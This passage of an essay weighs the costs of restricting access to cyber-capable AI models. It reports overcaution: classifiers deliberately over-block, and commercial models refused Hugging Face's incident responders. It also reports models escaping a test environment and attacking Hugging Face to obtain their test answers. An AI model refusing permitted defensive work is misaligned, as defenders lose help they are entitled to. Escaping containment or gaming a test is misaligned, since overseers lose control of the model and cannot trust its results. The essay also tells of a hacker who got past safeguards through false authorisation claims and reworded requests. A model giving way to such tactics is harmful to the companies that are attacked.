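or six fewer exploited flaws. The method assumes that attacks on both groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. That is doubtful here, because Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on, and attackers prefer the same software. PHP would belong to the searched group, and it still had the most serious emergency of October.

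## What restriction costs and who pays

Nobody can count the attacks that restriction prevented in 2026, but some of those it harmed have described how. The clearest case is Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

### Hugging Face's break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into the company's systems over a weekend in July through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted a model to reconstruct what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the work required sending them real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight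 GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused to help investigate the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they were Claude Opus and Fable, made by the American company Anthropic. The models that carried out the attack were also American. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

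Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, drew more attention than the break-in itself. The safeguards Hugging Face ran into were on models that anyone can buy, not on a restricted model like Mythos 5, and providers need those safeguards to release such models to the public at all. Vetting might have solved the problem, since OpenAI already offered approved defenders help with analysing malware, but a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to apply. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency. Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been a good reason to do it even if no provider had refused.

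The refusals probably delayed Hugging Face only briefly, because it had the staff and hardware to switch models. A small company might have neither. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company distributes open models, so he also has a commercial interest in broad access.

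### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would block requests from honest users. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the June dispute over Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

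In an example OpenAI published, a defender asks for an exploit for a publicly known flaw to confirm that a patch works. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. If the defender has vetted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it refuses to run the exploit against a live address, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do.

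Axios reported that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Nobody has published a rate. Even an accurate classifier can block far more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare. For example, if one in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's, then out of 1,000 requests it would block about one from an attacker and about 50 from legitimate users.

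Looser safeguards can let attackers through. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies after telling the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and he got around them by rewording his requests. Both models were older than Fable 5 and had weaker safeguards, so the same approach might not have worked on Fable 5. Still, his false claim of authorisation worked, while Hugging Face was blocked despite having a real emergency. A classifier that judges only the request will make both mistakes, which is the main argument for checking who the user is.

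Vetting also burdens defenders. OpenAI requires vetted users to protect their accounts against phishing. A company can meet this rule by confirming that its single sign-on system already has that protection, which is easy for a bank and harder for a five-person firm. OpenAI also monitors approved users for misuse, so a defender has to let an outside company see which of its systems are weak. Some will refuse, for the same reason that Hugging Face preferred to keep its logs on its own systems.

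### Who got in and who waited

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

Anthropic chose its partners for their reach. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours companies whose software is widely used over a county hospital or a town council, even if an attack would badly hurt the people who depend on it. The June expansion added organisations in power, water and health care, but Anthropic did not list local government among the new sectors.

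Small firms and individuals had a better chance of getting access from OpenAI, whose programme had accepted individual users since February. Selected maintainers of important open-source projects could also get its scanner and free credits. Anthropic opened applications to individuals only on 6 October, six months after announcing Mythos Preview. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3, a model close to Mythos Preview, for more than a month, although few volunteer maintainers have the hardware to run it.

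Some of these people lost less than the length of the wait suggests, because they could use public models in the meantime, and those models found plenty of flaws. Many maintainers were also so busy with existing reports that they couldn't have used another search tool. Security teams lost more if they had time to spare and a target that only the strongest model could handle.

### Advantages for chosen firms and countries

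A partner that sells security products can use the model to improve them while its competitors wait for access. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that managed access sharply divides organisations that have the model from those that don't, and they note that the first Glasswing group was mostly big American firms. The organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries. They included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026).

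Ten days later, a US export order showed how little an ally could rely on that access. It required a licence before a foreign person from any country could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called such a worldwide requirement unprecedented. Two weeks later the government exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but Anthropic's international partners still had to wait for further talks. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

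Defenders in countries that are not American allies are less likely to get access. OpenAI's plan for extending vetted access mentions allied democracies, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. A water utility in a non-allied country may run the same software as one in Texas. It benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes that software, but it cannot use the restricted model to check its own systems.

### Lost sales, lost research and false reassurance

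Restriction also costs the developers money. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new revenue chief, yet the company gave only a handful of partners Astra's full cyber abilities. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market, even for customers who wanted it for work unrelated to security. It gave partners free use of the model and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. Some sales may have been delayed rather than lost, and neither company has said how much revenue it gave up.

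Outside researchers lose the chance to check a developer's claims. Ee and Kraprayoon note that managed access made it hard to verify whether Mythos was as great an advance as Anthropic said. Government institutes in Britain and the US did test the model, but independent academics had no equivalent access.

Restricting access may also make people without it feel safer than they are. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the country's vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and many elderly people were unvaccinated. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. A hospital that puts off replacing old equipment because attackers don't yet have Mythos would be making the same mistake.

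It is unknown whether anyone delayed repairs because access to the models was restricted. Many organisations were patching slowly long before the restrictions, and the companies did not encourage complacency. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had a "limited window" to prepare.

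### The case for a few months' delay

Supporters of gating answer most of these complaints by pointing to shared software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, so people who could never have used Mythos Preview still get part of the benefit. Anthropic also warned in June that rivals might release models of the same class without safeguards. On that view, repairs that Anthropic's partners made to any widely used program before such a release justified some unfairness in who got the model.

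This works well for a browser that updates itself but badly for an infusion pump whose manufacturer must approve every patch. It doesn't help with mistakes in an organisation's own code or settings, which no Glasswing partner will ever examine. The figure of 100 million people describes how bad an attack could be, but judging what the delay was worth also requires knowing how likely such an attack was and how much the repairs reduced the risk.

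### Uren's case that open weights make the gate moot

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued on 26 June that keeping dangerous models from attackers was "an unwinnable battle". He pointed to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.5, which an independent evaluation had found competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cyber tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Those two models were only one to two months older. Skilled researchers were also learning to get more out of models like Kimi. Uren thought the Addis Ababa hacker could already have automated his attacks to the same degree with an open model on his own computer.

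He wanted governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. He argued that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own systems and those of private companies.

Uren was right about ordinary hacking, which Anthropic's access restrictions were never going to stop. His evidence was weaker for building exploits, the work that made Mythos Preview unusual. When he wrote, the release of GLM-5.3's weights was still two months away, and nobody could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at this work. A restriction that works for only five months can still be worth having if its drawbacks aren't too great. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had made his argument much stronger for Firefox than for Chrome.

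### Using the time for tools and installation

Ee and Kraprayoon support restricting access but think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for helping the defenders who need it most. They assume that open-weight models trail by about eight months. The measured lags were shorter, so defenders have less than eight months to carry out what Ee and Kraprayoon propose.

They want governments to begin by deciding whom to help first. One option is to start with companies that already protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for clients. Another is to start where an attack would do the most damage, which depends partly on how long repairs would take. An electricity grid with good fail-safes might recover in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

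Developers then have to turn a model into a tool that a hospital can use. National laboratories could build digital copies of industrial control systems so that developers can test tools without endangering the real systems. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. Finally, someone has to install the tools, and Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities that cannot compete with banks for security staff.

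The US government has started on a small part of this. Project Lifeline 250 will give hospitals in South Carolina free cybersecurity help, following a similar scheme for water systems in Texas. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the plan on 27 October, almost seven months after Glasswing began.

Ee and Kraprayoon concede that training skilled staff could take years and that a regulated hospital needs time to learn to trust a new tool, whereas the head start lasts months. New security products can also add flaws, and attackers often get in through such products. Most of the benefits of Ee and Kraprayoon's programme would come after the head start had ended. This timing makes the programme worth doing whether or not access is restricted, and it weakens the case for extending restrictions until the work is complete.

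### The dispute over weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the same argument arose over mathematics. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Governments were already planning to replace that encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, and had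 moved the replacement of their own encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and described it as unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

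The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she distinguished between delaying publication and delaying discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

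Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument while keeping their own methods secret, so the three agree more than the week's headlines suggested. They disagree about whether to pause. The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft, since a spy cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. But a pause at two American companies would not stop anyone else, and it could leave defenders unaware of which systems to replace first.

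Defenders also need a longer head start for cryptography than for other software. A maintainer can patch a flaw in one program within days, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses it, and organisations expect to take years to replace them all. Replacement also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. But in July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the move to new algorithms was already under way.

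Secrecy also did immediate harm by leaving outsiders with urgent warnings but not the details they needed to judge them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

### A break-even calculation

Another month of restriction is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the total losses it causes in that month. The harm prevented is the extra damage attackers would do if they could all use the model, multiplied by the share of that damage that restriction stops. The share is below 100% because some attackers have substitutes. The losses include what excluded defenders lose by not having the model, plus refused work, lost sales and the cost of vetting.

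Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 excluded organisations each lose $2,000 a month until a substitute appears. After that, the restriction prevents much less harm, but the organisations also lose less because they can use the substitute too.

| Millions of dollars a month | Before an open-weight substitute | After one |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damage if everyone had the model | 500 | 500 |
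| Share the gate stops | 60% | 20% |
| Damage prevented | 300 | 100 |
| Loss to excluded defenders | 200 | 100 |
| Refused work, lost sales and vetting | 40 | 40 |
| Net benefit of another month | 60 | −40 |

Before the substitute is available, the gate must stop 48% of the extra damage (240 out of 500) to break even. Afterwards the break-even point falls to 28%, but the gate stops only 20%, so the developer should open it. The result depends on whether the substitute helps attackers or excluded defenders more, which is the central comparison in Commey's model.

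The $500 million figure is plausible. Ee and Kraprayoon put the damage from cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars. If it were $200 billion a year, an extra $500 million a month would be a 3% increase. The same expected cost could also come from a one-percentage-point increase in the monthly chance of a $50 billion attack. Five months would then have a 95% chance of passing without the extra attack, so a quiet period would be almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right.

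Nobody has measured how much extra damage unrestricted access would cause, how much of that damage restriction would prevent, or how much excluded defenders lose. Developers could measure some of the smaller effects themselves. Anthropic, for example, could have reviewers check a random sample of the requests that Fable 5 diverts and publish how many came from people doing legitimate work.
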